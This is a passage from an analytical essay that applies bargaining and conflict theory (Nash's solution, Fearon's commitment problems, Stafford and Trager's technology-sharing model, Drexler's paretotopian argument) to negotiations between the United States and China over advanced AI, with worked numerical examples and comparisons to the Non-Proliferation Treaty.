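This reasoning requires the parties to see the costs of a breakdown in the same way. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, found that its conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small departures from that assumption. In a later model by Vetschera and a colleague, a similar process still settles on a version of Nash's solution when the parties' expectations differ, but it gives the parties unequal weights.

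A party's strength in bargaining depends much more on its attitude to a breakdown, or to a deal almost as bad, than on its attitude to risk in general. Rausser and Simon show that a party can be more cautious than another about every gamble between reasonably good outcomes and still be the tougher bargainer against any opponent. A government with a cautious budget policy may therefore bargain hard over AI if it can face failed talks calmly.

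Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise a more basic objection. The 33.3/66.7 split involves no gamble, so it is odd that attitudes to gambling should determine it. They point out that a utility curve reflects both how much a party dislikes risk and how much less it values extra money as it gets richer. They then apply Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates the two. In that theory, making one of two risk-averse parties more cautious doesn't change the Nash split, so the disadvantage depends on the standard theory of choice under risk.

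### When the agreement itself is risky

The 1981 theorem covers agreements whose payoffs are certain. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed that risk aversion can help a party if an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal. The other side must then offer better terms to compensate that party for the risk of signing.

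Suppose the parties bargain over each one's chance of winning a lottery in which the winner gets 16 and the loser gets 4. Party 1 again has utility √x and party 2 is risk neutral. If each would get 1 if talks failed, Nash's solution gives party 1 a 37.5 percent chance of winning. If each would get 9, party 1's chance rises to 54.2 percent, because losing the lottery is now worse than having no deal.

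The parties also have less room to agree in the second case. Party 1 needs at least a 50 percent chance of winning and party 2 needs at least 41.7 percent, which leaves only 8.3 percentage points to bargain over. If party 1 were much more risk averse, no odds would satisfy both.

An agreement to pause AI development could carry this kind of risk, since a state that paused while its rival cheated might end up worse off than if it had raced. A cautious state could therefore accept worse terms than a bolder one when negotiating licence fees, but insist on better terms before agreeing to a pause.

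### Three reasons to fear a race

A government may fear an AI race because it dislikes gambles, because it thinks a catastrophe is likely, or because it would mind a catastrophe more than its rival would. In the model, disliking gambles changes the curvature of the utility function, thinking a catastrophe is likely changes the probabilities, and minding one more changes the payoff from a catastrophe.

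Suppose two evenly matched states are dividing gains worth 100. If talks fail, they race, and each gets 40 if the race goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, so each has an expected fallback of 36. The table changes one thing at a time and assumes that each state knows the other's attitude to risk.

| Change | Fallbacks | Gain from agreement | Split |
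|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 and 36 | 28 | 50/50 |
| Party 1 dislikes risk (utility √x) | 32.4 and 36 | 31.6 | 47.5/52.5 |
| Party 1 thinks the chance is 30% | 28 and 36 | 36 | 46/54 |
| Party 1 counts a catastrophe as −80 | 28 and 36 | 36 | 46/54 |
| Both think the chance is 30% | 28 and 28 | 44 | 50/50 |

In the second row, 32.4 is the sure payment that party 1 would accept in place of the race. The third and fourth rows give the same split, but new evidence could change party 1's estimate of the danger without changing how much it cares about the harm. That estimate could also be wrong, and if the true chance is 10 percent, party 1 gives up 4 because of the mistake.

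It is hard to tell from a party's demands whether it is averse to risk or pessimistic about its chances. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, gives the example of a dispute that would pay a party 100 or 200 with equal probability. A risk-neutral party would accept as little as 150, and a risk-averse party with utility √x would accept about 146. But if the risk-averse party thought its chance of getting 200 was 54 percent, it would also hold out for about 150. Its optimism would offset its risk aversion, and its opponent could not detect either from its demand.

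In the table, the more frightened party has to concede more because an agreement would remove the danger, but fear doesn't always have this effect. If the agreement only divided profits and both states kept racing, the expected harm would reduce the value of the deal and of the fallback equally, and the split would stay at 50/50. If the agreement added to the danger, perhaps by sending advanced chips to a careless rival, fear would improve party 1's terms. If party 1 expected 8 in additional harm from the deal, the deal would have to give it 4 more.

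### Brinkmanship

A government can exploit its rival's fear by creating a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling described such tactics, known as brinkmanship, as "threats that leave something to chance". Nobody would believe a threat to cause a catastrophe deliberately, because the party making it would not want to carry it out once talks had failed. Brinkmanship partly avoids this problem. During a deadlock over AI, a state might shorten its safety tests or give its systems more autonomy, and offer to stop once its rival gave way.

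Suppose two states each demand 55 and offer the other 45. State 1 values a catastrophe at −80 and state 2 values it at 0. By Zeuthen's reasoning, state 1 can bear up to a 7.4 percent risk of catastrophe rather than concede, and state 2 can bear up to 18.2 percent. If state 2 creates a 10 percent risk, state 1 should concede.

Party 1 therefore has a reason to appear less afraid of catastrophe than it is. If it convinced party 2 that it also valued a catastrophe at 0, party 2 could no longer expect it to back down at a 10 percent risk. But if both parties held out for three rounds at 10 percent each, the chance of catastrophe would reach 27 percent. The danger is greatest when both are pretending to be less afraid than they are and neither knows how much risk the other will really accept.

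In a model by Rasmusen, each party chooses how tough to be. Being tougher can win a party a larger share, but it always makes a breakdown more likely. A party with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. As a result, identical parties split the gains equally, but a party that is more risk averse than the other still gets less.

Looking reckless is not always the best strategy. Osborne analysed bargaining as a contest of endurance in which neither party knows the other's attitude to risk, and found that a party may want to seem more risk averse than it is. In AI negotiations, a state's reputation for recklessness could also make a rival doubt that it would keep its word. The rival might then ask for stricter inspections or better terms to make up for the risk of being cheated.

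Fear is less of a handicap if both sides share it. In the table, when party 2 also comes to put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, party 1's share rises from 46 back to 50 and the gain from agreement rises from 36 to 44. So although a frightened state has a reason to hide its fear, it would do better still by convincing its rival that the danger is real. Party 2 may suspect that party 1's warnings are a bargaining tactic, since they would help party 1 even if they were false. Safety tests that party 2's own engineers could repeat would be more persuasive.

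Party 2 might accept the evidence privately and deny it in public. If party 1 believed the denial, party 2 would get 54 instead of 50. But if the bluff made the talks collapse, party 2 would get only its true fallback, which would now be 28. If the talks would otherwise certainly succeed, bluffing is worthwhile only if it creates less than about a 15 percent chance of failure.

### Experiments on risk aversion

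In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (1985, final version 1988), Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested both the disadvantage and Roth and Rothblum's exception in three experiments. They first measured how cautious participants were by offering them choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery paying $16 or $4. They then matched more cautious participants with less cautious ones to bargain over lottery tickets. In one game, players received more if they failed to agree than if they agreed and lost the lottery. In the other, they received less. Theory predicts that the more cautious player gets better terms in the first game than in the second.

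The results only modestly supported this prediction. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that the effect of risk aversion was smaller than some effects that bargaining theory does not predict at all. In an earlier experiment, two players bargained over each one's chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one and $5 for the other. When the $5 player did not know the other's prize, agreements clustered around equal chances. When the $5 player knew both prizes, many pairs gave the $20 player only a 20 percent chance, which made their expected winnings equal. Nash's solution predicts equal chances in both cases. Because the prizes were small, the experiments may understate how much risk aversion matters when a party could lose a large part of its wealth.

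*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In its experiment, 48 students bargained in pairs over totals averaging €20. One player received a fixed payment and the other received whatever was left, but if they failed to agree, both got nothing. The estimates imply that a fixed-payment player with utility √x accepted about €1 less than a risk-neutral one. Nash's solution predicts a difference of about €3.30 when the total is certain and the other player is risk neutral. When the total was certain, nearly all agreements were 50/50 splits, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

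Players who bore the risk received compensation for it. The average agreed payment to the other player fell from €10.16 when the total was certain to €8.80 when it was equally likely to be €12 or €28. The risk also raised the share of talks that failed from 4 percent to 19 percent, perhaps because the players disagreed about how much compensation was fair. Theory predicted that the more cautious risk-bearers would benefit most, but the less cautious ones did, possibly because their opponents couldn't see how cautious they were and paid them as much as they would have paid an average person. A state that wasn't worried about the risks of an AI agreement might likewise get compensation by pretending to be worried.

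Beliefs may matter more than attitudes to risk. Dickinson measured both for 63 pairs of players, who then bargained over $2 in each of 15 rounds. When both players got nothing if talks failed, 18 percent of rounds ended without a deal. When a computer would instead pick a random division, from a range centred on an equal split, 58 percent ended without a deal if the possible divisions varied little and 61 percent if they varied a lot. Much of the increase from 18 percent was probably because the computer still divided the whole $2, so players lost less by failing to agree.

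On average, players on both sides expected the computer's division to favour them, and more so when it was less predictable. Pairs with more optimistic expectations failed to agree significantly more often. Risk aversion had no significant effect on the failure rate, but it led to worse terms for players in one role, though not clearly for those in the other.

If governments behave similarly, uncertainty about an AI race could make agreement harder even though both dislike risk. Each might assume that it would win the race or that any accident would happen to the other. Evidence that a catastrophe would hurt both would leave less room for this optimism than a general warning that the future is uncertain would.

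## Delaying a deal while a lead grows

A state that expects its lead in AI to grow could ask for better terms next year, so it may seem to have good reason to delay a deal. Suppose two states are dividing total gains of 100. Their fallbacks this year are 30 for the leader and 20 for the follower, which gives a split of 55/45. Both know that next year the fallbacks will be 60 and 10, which gives 75/25. If each discounts next year's payoffs by 10 percent, waiting is worth 67.5 to the leader. It will therefore refuse any share below 67.5 now, including the 55 that its present fallback would justify.

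But the follower's 25 next year is worth only 22.5 now, so it would accept any deal today that gave it at least that much. Waiting is worth 90 to the two states together, while agreeing now is worth 100. Both do better with an immediate binding deal that gives the leader anything between 67.5 and 77.5. If they treat waiting as the disagreement point, the leader gets 72.5 and the follower gets 27.5. The growing lead gets the leader better terms today, but doesn't explain why the two would delay.

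The states may not even need a long contract. Suppose the gains arrive as 10 a year forever, which is worth 100 today at the same discount rate. The states could divide this year's 10 and bargain again next year on the new terms. The leader ends up with 77.5 in total if it takes all of this year's 10, and 67.5 if the follower takes it all. One-year deals can therefore produce any split in the range, so something else must cause the delay.

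### When the follower has a reason to act early

One-year deals fail if the follower can get more by acting now than the leader can credibly promise to give it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to a damaging fight. He argued that they might fail mainly because they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or because they face a commitment problem.

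Powell (2006) worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* how fast power has to shift for the second problem to cause a fight. Suppose two evenly matched states are bargaining over gains worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. Next year one state's chance will rise to 90 percent, and fighting will be worth 72 to it.

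Both states would prefer an equal split forever to fighting now. But next year the rising state could get 72 by force, so nobody would believe its promise to accept less. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's 10, plus the 28 that it could not take by force next year, which is worth 25.2 today. That comes to 35.2, less than the 40 the declining state can get by fighting now.

In general, bargaining breaks down if

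δM1′ − M1 > S − (M1 + M2),

where M1 and M2 are what the rising and declining states could secure by force today, M1′ is what the rising state could secure next year, and δ is the value today of one unit next year. The right-hand side is the gain from agreement, with force as each side's fallback. In the example, the left-hand side is 24.8 and the right-hand side is 20.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning went up by 10 percentage points a year, the state could credibly offer as much as 56.8 in the first year, and its chance could reach the same 90 percent without a fight. If its chance went up in a single jump, peace would hold only if the jump left it below about 83 percent.

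Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

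Better information about an opponent would not remove the problem. Powell notes that Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler in 1939 as it grew surer of what he wanted. He also describes a separate motive for fighting, avoiding the long-run cost of staying armed, which McBride and Skaperdas's experiment illustrated.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. For a follower to start such a war, it would have to expect a very fast shift in power and have a response available now that was worth taking. The earlier doubts about sabotage apply here. If a strike on the leader's data centres were worth only 20 to the follower, the same as its fallback in the opening example, the follower would do better to accept a series of one-year deals.

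A leader can also reduce the danger by limiting its own growth. If the rising state in Powell's example could hold its chance of winning at 80 percent, it could credibly offer up to 42.4 and avoid the fight. Fearon sees a precedent in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A leader in AI might therefore have a selfish reason to slow down, provided its rival could see that it had.

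### When sharing changes the balance of power

Chips and models are part of what the parties would divide, but they also affect each party's strength in later talks. A leader may fear that any technology it shares will help the follower demand more. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modeled this problem with two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each state's share affects its chance of winning a war in the next round.

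Fearon found that the states never fight if small transfers have only small effects on each side's odds of winning a war. Instead, one state gives up a little at a time. Suppose that two states each have half of the world's advanced chips, that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the chips, and that fighting would do state 2 harm equal to a fifth of the value of everything at stake. If only state 1 can make demands and the discount rate is the same as before, the model implies that state 1 takes another 2 percentage points of the chips each year. State 2 always prefers this small loss to a war, and after 25 years it has no chips left.

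If extra chips have less effect on the odds, the concessions stop at a stable division that leaves both states with a substantial share.

War becomes possible when transferring something small, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. The AI equivalent might be the last batch of chips or the last technique that a state needs to build a system that can improve itself. If the leading state believed that sharing would take its rival over such a threshold, it would have good reason to refuse, even if both could gain from a deal they were sure to keep. It might still share older technology that had only a gradual effect.

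### Optimism on both sides

The opening example assumes that both states expect the same terms next year. Suppose instead that the follower expects to catch up and get 50, while the leader still expects 75. Waiting is then worth 45 to the follower and 67.5 to the leader. Together they want at least 112.5, but there is only 100 to divide. They can't agree whenever the follower expects more than about 36.

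A weakness of this explanation is that each side's hopes depend on a deal the other would have to accept next year, when the other may be just as optimistic. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz shows why this matters. Suppose two players are dividing 100, which loses 30 percent of its value with every round of delay, and each is certain that it will make all the remaining offers. If only one round remains after this one, each expects to take everything in that round, which is worth 70 today. They can't both get 70 out of 100 now, so they wait.

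Now suppose that three more rounds remain. The players know that they would not agree in the second of those rounds, because each would expect to take everything in the third. A player who refused an offer in the first would therefore have to wait two rounds for a prize worth only 49 at the time of refusal. The player making the offer could give the other 49 and keep 51. Each player expects to be the one making that offer, but 51 in the next round is worth only 35.7 today. The two claims of 35.7 total less than 100, so the players agree at once.

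Yildiz proves more generally that if both players know they will stay optimistic for long enough, they settle immediately, because neither can expect to win much from an opponent who will still be holding out. So a follower that expected the leader to remain confident for years should not count on getting 50 next year.

Optimism explains delay better when both sides expect an event to settle who is stronger. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, model bargaining power that changes only at important events and then lasts. If each side expects to hold 75 percent of the bargaining power after an election, then with a 10 percent discount for waiting, each will accept no less than 67.5 percent of the gains now. Together these shares exceed 100 percent, so no deal is possible before the election. Afterwards they know who won and soon agree. Simsek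 and Yildiz cite a finding that the US Congress passed 25 percent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. In late 1999, House Republicans were reluctant to compromise on tax cuts because they hoped to win back the presidency. Republicans won it back and passed a large tax cut in 2001.

In related work, Yildiz finds that optimists may also wait because each expects events to persuade the other. The release of new AI models could be such an event. If American and Chinese officials each believed that their country's next models would prove its superiority, both would prefer to negotiate after the release. But a new model seldom settles for long who is ahead, and the country that is behind may soon want to wait for the following one. The delay would probably be longer if each government believed that the race had a finish line and that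 it would get there first. Yildiz's result on immediate agreement is less reassuring in that case, because it concerns hopes about a future deal, and a state that expects to win without any deal may simply wait to win.

### Waiting for the gains to grow

Delay can also be good for both parties. *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) studies bargaining in which the total to be divided changes at random while the parties talk. *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models* (Merlo and Tang, 2011) gives the example of investors who must decide when to sell a portfolio and how to divide the proceeds. If the price is likely to rise fast enough, they should all want to wait.

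Suppose the total gains in the opening example will grow from 100 to 120 by next year, and both parties discount next year's gains by 10 percent. Next year's split will be 85/35, which is worth 76.5 to the leader and 31.5 to the follower today. These values add up to 108, so no division of 100 now would satisfy both. They should wait whenever they expect the total to grow by more than about 11 percent. *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997) shows that when the parties can transfer value freely and discount the future equally, the outcome is efficient and the date of the deal doesn't depend on who makes the offers, although the division does.

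This is the most defensible reason for a leader to postpone sharing, since AI may well be worth much more in a few years. But in the model, the parties can divide only what exists when they agree. If two governments could sign an enforceable contract over future gains, they could fix their shares now and let the total grow afterwards. Waiting may also mean another year of racing. In the example, if the two states' arms spending and expected harm in that year totalled more than 8, they would do better to settle immediately.

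When it is efficient to delay a deal, optimism can make the players wait too long. In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) considers players who are each sure they will make the next offer. Suppose the total they are dividing has a 50 percent chance each year of rising to 100 and staying there. With a 10 percent annual discount, they should settle now if the total is at least 82. Ortner's formulas imply that they wait unless it is at least 86. The waste disappears if they can make offers very frequently, because the right to make the next offer is then worth almost nothing.

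### Paying a follower to stop

A leader might also offer the follower something in return for leaving the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether such a deal could hold without anyone to enforce it. In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period. It sometimes produces a discovery, but it can also cause a failure that hurts both states. Any discovery at the frontier might be the last one needed for "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

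If the leader pays the follower over time to stop racing, the agreement can collapse before the first payment. While the follower does no research, the leader moves further ahead. Eventually the follower is so far behind that it would not rejoin the race even if the payments stopped, so the leader stops them. The follower can foresee this and would start racing again just before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller lead, back to the first payment. A single large payment at the start is no better, because the follower could take it and continue racing.

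Sharing technology avoids this problem. The follower does no research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the lead stays the same. If the leader ever failed to share, the follower could return to the race with as good a chance as it had at the beginning, so its threat to do so remains believable. The leader can pursue transformative AI without competition from the follower, which gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

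A deal based on payments does hold in some versions of the model, especially when discoveries are rare enough for the follower to expect many payments before they stop. Sharing works better than paying when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. Letting the follower use the leader's models over the internet would probably have the same weakness as money, because the follower would learn little about building its own models and the leader could cut off its access.

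### A lead that is neither too small nor too large

The size of the lead determines whether both states would accept a sharing deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it is worth −4. The states then behave as follows.

| Leader is ahead by | Would the leader share? | Would the follower stop? |
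|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more discoveries | No | Yes |

A follower only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three discoveries ahead is too confident to give away 0.45 per period for each discovery it shares. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader shares only when it fears defeat enough to give something up to prevent it. If the loser of the race lost only 1 instead of 4, the follower would stop at any distance, but the leader would never share.

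The Goldilocks effect occurs only when ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind either drops out without compensation or accepts a deal, which the leader offers to avoid the failures that the follower's research would cause. If they are worth a lot, both states keep researching no matter how far behind the follower is. Some sharing deals remain possible even when one side can't observe whether the other is complying, but secret research rules out others.

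### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager find a similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could soon grow rapidly. There are still only nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and all parties agreed to help each other with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and provides some of that help.

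The negotiations support the idea that followers had to be close to being able to build a bomb to influence the terms. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology, and their early talks dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Many other countries objected that this would divide the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology.

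Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes this account. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and points out that it shared technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer was essential to persuading other countries to join. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers did make their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

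The treaty's record also shows a danger of sharing. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty made this less likely. Shared knowledge doesn't bring the follower closer to the leader in the model, because the lead stays constant, but a real leader might not know which civilian knowledge would turn out to have military uses.

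The comparison with AI is also weaker because many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had a superpower ally to protect them, and neither superpower had to leave the race. Under an AI deal on the model's terms, China would have to let the United States reach the most powerful technology first. Civilian benefits that satisfied a protected middle power might be far too little for a great power that feared domination.

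### Where the United States and China might fall

Tests of public models suggest that China is behind by months rather than years. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report suggested stronger performance, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. By July, Chinese companies had released stronger models. CAISI judged that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

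The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, with its American rivals. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The lead may well have shrunk since CAISI's April tests, so eight months is better read as an estimate for April than as the present gap. Public tests also leave out models that companies use internally, and they don't measure how quickly a government could put a model to military use.

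China seems to be a follower that would stay in the race without a deal. Ordinary AI advances seem to pay even for companies behind the frontier. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and that its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Revenue is not profit, and investors may be too hopeful, but these figures suggest that Chinese companies would continue their research even with little chance of winning.

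That leaves two main possibilities. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, both countries will race however large the lead is. If they are only moderately valuable, the lead could be in the range where sharing works, or China could be too close behind to accept a sharing deal. A lead of a few months makes the last possibility quite plausible. China may already learn a lot from published American research, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

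The model has no natural conversion from discoveries to months. With the invented payoffs in its example, the workable lead is two discoveries, a fifth of the ten that the states expect to need for transformative AI. Different payoffs would change that fraction. At one fifth, the workable lead would be about eight months if transformative AI were 40 months away, and about three months if it were 15 months away. American and Chinese officials could agree on how many months separate their models and still disagree about whether a sharing deal was worth having, if they disagreed about how far away transformative AI was.

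## Whether larger gains weaken the reward for threats

If AI made two rival states a thousand times richer, neither might care much whether it got 50 or 60 percent of the total. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the prospect of such growth could give rivals a strong reason to cooperate. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

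Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and party 1 takes 90 percent of the new total, party 2's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15, so party 2 has good reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold and party 1 again takes 90 percent, party 2 ends up with 100, which is 200 times what it had. Drexler also assumes that utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. He concludes that taking everything is worth only a little more than a reasonable share, and that trying to take it would provoke a conflict that puts the whole gain at risk.

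Under logarithmic utility, raising a party's share from 50 to 90 percent adds the same utility however large the total is, because it always multiplies the party's resources by 1.8. Drexler accepts this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 article with the same title as the talk, but replies that people judge such choices from their current circumstances. Most would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

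The argument holds without this claim about psychology, because growth also increases how much a party loses if it grabs for more and fails. The table measures utility as the natural logarithm of how many times richer a party becomes. It assumes that a party that tries for 90 percent and fails keeps only its original half unit.

| Growth of the total | Utility of an equal share | Utility of 90 percent | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
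|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

With linear utility, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 71 to 44 percent, so the result depends heavily on assuming logarithmic utility. Under that assumption, smaller demands also justify little risk. After thousandfold growth, a party should try for 60 percent instead of 50 only if the risk of failure is below 2.6 percent.

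The argument also requires the parties to decide on all the growth at once. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler applies it only to one large move, not to a series of small steps. Ten doublings in a row also multiply the total by about a thousand, but a party that looked only at the next doubling would accept a 46 percent risk to get a 90 percent share instead of half. States that bargained again every year would face this kind of choice. To treat the whole expansion as one step, they would need a deal that covered all of it and that both sides expected to last.

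### Threats of a fixed size and threats that grow

When two parties with linear utility divide money, lowering party 2's fallback by 10 moves 5 to party 1, whether the total gains are 100 or 100,000. Although 5 is a trivial fraction of 100,000, a threat that costs party 1 4 still earns it a profit of 1.

When the gains are larger, the parties lose more if the talks collapse. Suppose that the fallbacks are 20 and 10, and that the talks would certainly succeed if party 1 made no threat. When the total gains are 100, the threat is worth making if it creates less than a 12.5 percent chance of collapse. When they are 100,000, that chance must be below 0.01 percent. So Drexler's warning that greed brings risk holds even without logarithmic utility, but it applies mainly to threats that could disrupt the talks. A stockpile that both sides have known about for years may add no risk.

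Larger gains increase the reward for threats if the parties would fight over the gains themselves. Spending in the contest model is proportional to the total gains, so the parties that each spent 20 when the total was 100 would each spend 20,000 if the total were 100,000. Both would be far richer with the larger total, but they would still use up 40 percent of it.

### The logarithmic case

With logarithmic utility, Nash's solution maximizes

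ln(x1/d1) × ln(x2/d2),

where the payoffs and fallbacks are now amounts of resources. Since party 2 gets S − x1, setting the derivative to zero gives

x1 × ln(x1/d1) = x2 × ln(x2/d2).

The stronger party's share then depends on what happens to the fallbacks as the total gains grow.

| Total gains | Fallbacks | Stronger party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2 and 1 | 52.5% |
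| 1,000 | 500 and 250 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 500 and 1 | 89% |

When the fallbacks stay at 2 and 1, growth removes most of the stronger party's advantage, as Drexler's argument suggests, but the last part disappears slowly. With logarithmic utility, the stronger party would still get 51.3 percent if the total gains were a million, whereas with linear utility its share would already be down to 50.05 percent at 1,000. More of the advantage remains under logarithmic utility because both parties are averse to risk, and the party with the smaller fallback has more to fear if talks collapse.

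When the fallbacks grow in proportion to the total, the ratios in the formula don't change, so neither does the split. Both parties are 250 times richer, but having twice the rival's fallback gives a party the same share as before.

The last row is the least favourable to Drexler's argument. The leader can capture half of the gains without a deal, and the follower almost none. With a deal, the leader gets 89 percent, compared with 75 percent under linear utility. The follower still gets over 100 times its fallback, so it should be eager to sign. But the leader gains about 365 units by learning to grow alone, which is a strong reason to race before the talks.

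Much therefore depends on which gains from AI a state could have without an agreement. A country with its own chips and data centres could automate its factories and laboratories during a dispute, which would raise its fallback. Gains that need foreign chips, foreign customers or freedom from sabotage would raise only the total to be divided. AI would probably bring both kinds, and the leader seems more likely than the follower to be able to grow alone.

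Drexler's best answer to this, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will advance, what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end. A state that accepted this would put a lower value on racing, which is its fallback if talks fail. But for this to make threats much less attractive, the state would have to see a real chance of losing nearly everything. If it expected failed talks to leave it with 300 out of 1,000, it would still accept a risk of failure above 50 percent for the chance to get 900 instead of 500.

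### Gains that exist only with an agreement

Trade between two countries raises what they have in total without raising what either would have after a war. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) models how this affects arming. Two equal countries each own R units of a resource such as land or oil. Each turns some of it into arms, and the rest goes into a disputed pool. If they fight, one of them wins the whole pool, with odds in proportion to its arms, but has nobody to trade with. If they settle, they divide the pool, make different goods and trade.

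The gains from trade depend on how easily one country's good can replace the other's, which the model measures with a number σ. The lower σ is, the more the countries gain from trade. When σ is 2, half of the pool with a trading partner is worth the same as the whole pool without one. When σ is below 2, the half with a partner is worth more.

Under Nash's solution, the countries always buy some arms, because arms improve their payoffs if talks fail. But Garfinkel and Syropoulos' formulas imply that the countries buy far fewer arms when trade is valuable.

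| σ | Payoff of each country if neither arms | Share of its resources each spends on arms under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41R | 37% |
| 2 | 2R | 20% |
| 1.5 | 4R | 4% |

If they expected to fight, each would spend half of its resources on arms in all three cases.

Other division rules can support peace with no arms. Under the equal sacrifice rule, both countries give up the same amount relative to their best possible outcomes. When σ is 2 or less, a country's best outcome is a division that leaves its partner enough to trade with. Arms can't improve that outcome, so neither country buys any.

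The split-the-surplus rule gives both countries the same gain over their payoffs from war. It differs from Nash's solution here because the countries can't pass value to each other one for one. When σ is between 1.5 and 2, they may settle without arms, but they may also get stuck with both arming. If both arm at σ = 2, each spends a third of its resources on arms, more than under Nash's solution. Below σ = 1.5, the unarmed outcome breaks down because a country would gain by buying a few arms while its rival had none. Larger gains from trade therefore don't always make peace easier.

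These results cover a single period. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that they may not hold over several periods, when a country might fight to avoid the long-run cost of staying armed. Students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment fought for this reason.

In the model, greater wealth and greater dependence between countries also have separate effects, which Drexler's argument combines. If both countries' resources grew a thousandfold and σ stayed the same, their spending on arms would grow a thousandfold too. Only greater dependence on each other reduces the fraction of their resources they spend on arms. AI might reduce that dependence by letting each country make what it now imports, and both could then become much richer and arm more heavily.

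### When states care about relative position

Growth is also less reassuring if states mainly want to be ahead. As Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy*, states have no central authority to protect them, so they try to preserve their relative power. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express this by defining a country's security as

own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability,

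where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" above zero. A country that slows down to make its AI safer loses security if its rival keeps going. In their model, both countries therefore cut safety to the lowest workable level. They expect the same of AI companies that care about being ahead of each other.

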